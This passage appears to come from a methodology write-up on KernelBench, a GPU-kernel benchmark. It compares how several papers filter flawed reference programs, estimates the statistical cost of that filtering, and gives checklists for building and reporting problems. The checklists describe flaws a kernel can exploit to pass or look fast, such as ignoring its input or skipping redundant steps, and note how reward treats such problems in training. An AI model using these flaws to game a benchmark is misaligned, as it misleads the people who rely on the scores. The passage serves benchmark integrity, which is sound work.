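| KernelBench v0 | 250 | Keeps all of them |
| METR | 205 | Removes or modifies those with suspicious outputs |
| KernelBench v0.1 | 250 | Repairs many but leaves 23, 80 and 83 constant |
| Lange and colleagues, after exclusions | 112, none from Level 3 | Removes them along with many ordinary chains |
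| Zhang and colleagues | 247 | Removes 23, 80 and 83 |
| Hari and colleagues | 59 | Excludes 80 and 24, and reviews individual kernels |

Scores from different rows are not comparable, even for the same model on the same GPU. The change from v0 to v0.1 is the largest, because it affects ordinary problems too. The running time of the ReLU reference program rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds, and that of a program for multiplying batches of matrices rose from 0.104 to 8.47 milliseconds. A kernel that was faster on the small version of a problem because it avoided start-up time may be no faster than the reference on the large one.

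The name v0.1 may not identify a single set of programs either. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's announcement lists a bell curve as the default for random inputs, but the ReLU problem that Zhang and colleagues print draws numbers between 0 and 1. The suite may have changed again after the announcement. Lange and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by identifying the exact commit (the saved state of the code) they audited.

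Heavy filtering also makes the results less precise. Suppose a model beats PyTorch on half the problems, and treat these as a random sample of possible problems. The standard error of fast_1 is then

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

The standard error of a 50% success rate is 5.0 percentage points with all 100 Level 2 problems and 5.1 with 97, so excluding three problems barely increases it. With the 31 Level 2 problems that Lange and colleagues kept, it is 9.0, and a real difference of 10 points between two models would be hard to distinguish from chance.

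The right treatment depends on the flaw. Constant-output programs are few and easy to repair or exclude. Wasteful formulas and reorderable sums are more common, and some resemble real code, so it makes more sense to keep them and report their speedups separately. Chains whose only redundant step takes little compute can stay as they are.

### Checklist for a new reference program

1. Write down what the program is for and why it needs each step. If a step has no purpose except to make the chain longer, remove it.
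2. Note the shape of the tensor after each step. Look for a mean, softmax or normalization along a dimension of size 1.
3. Note the range of possible values too. A clamp after a minimum, or a second activation after ReLU, may have nothing left to change.
4. If a sum or mean directly follows a matrix multiplication or convolution, check whether the program could add first. To prevent this, put a nonlinear step between them and make sure the inputs exercise it.
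5. Give normalization layers unequal scales and shifts, as they would have after training.
6. Submit a kernel that ignores its input. If it passes, change the program, the inputs or the tolerance.
7. Write the shortest equivalent program in ordinary PyTorch and time both. If the short one is much faster, use it as the reference or state that finding it is part of the task.
8. Have a strong model optimize the program, and read the result before publishing the problem.
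9. Give every later change a new version number, and keep the old program available.

### Checklist for reporting results on an old one

1. Give the exact commit, the GPU, the precision settings, and whether the baseline used eager mode or torch.compile.
2. Decide which problems to exclude before looking at the models' scores. List each one with the reason.
3. Report the average both with and without the excluded problems.
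4. Report the median or fast_1 next to the geometric mean, and list the largest speedups individually.
5. For each unusually fast kernel, say which of the reference program's steps it skips and under what conditions the output is still correct.
6. Where a kernel relies on algebra, also give the running time of the simplified program in ordinary PyTorch, so that readers can separate the two gains.
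7. Compare systems only on problems that both attempted in the same version. If the older paper published results for each problem, recompute its average on the shared set.
8. If the benchmark also serves as training data, say whether the affected problems were in the training set and how the reward treated them.
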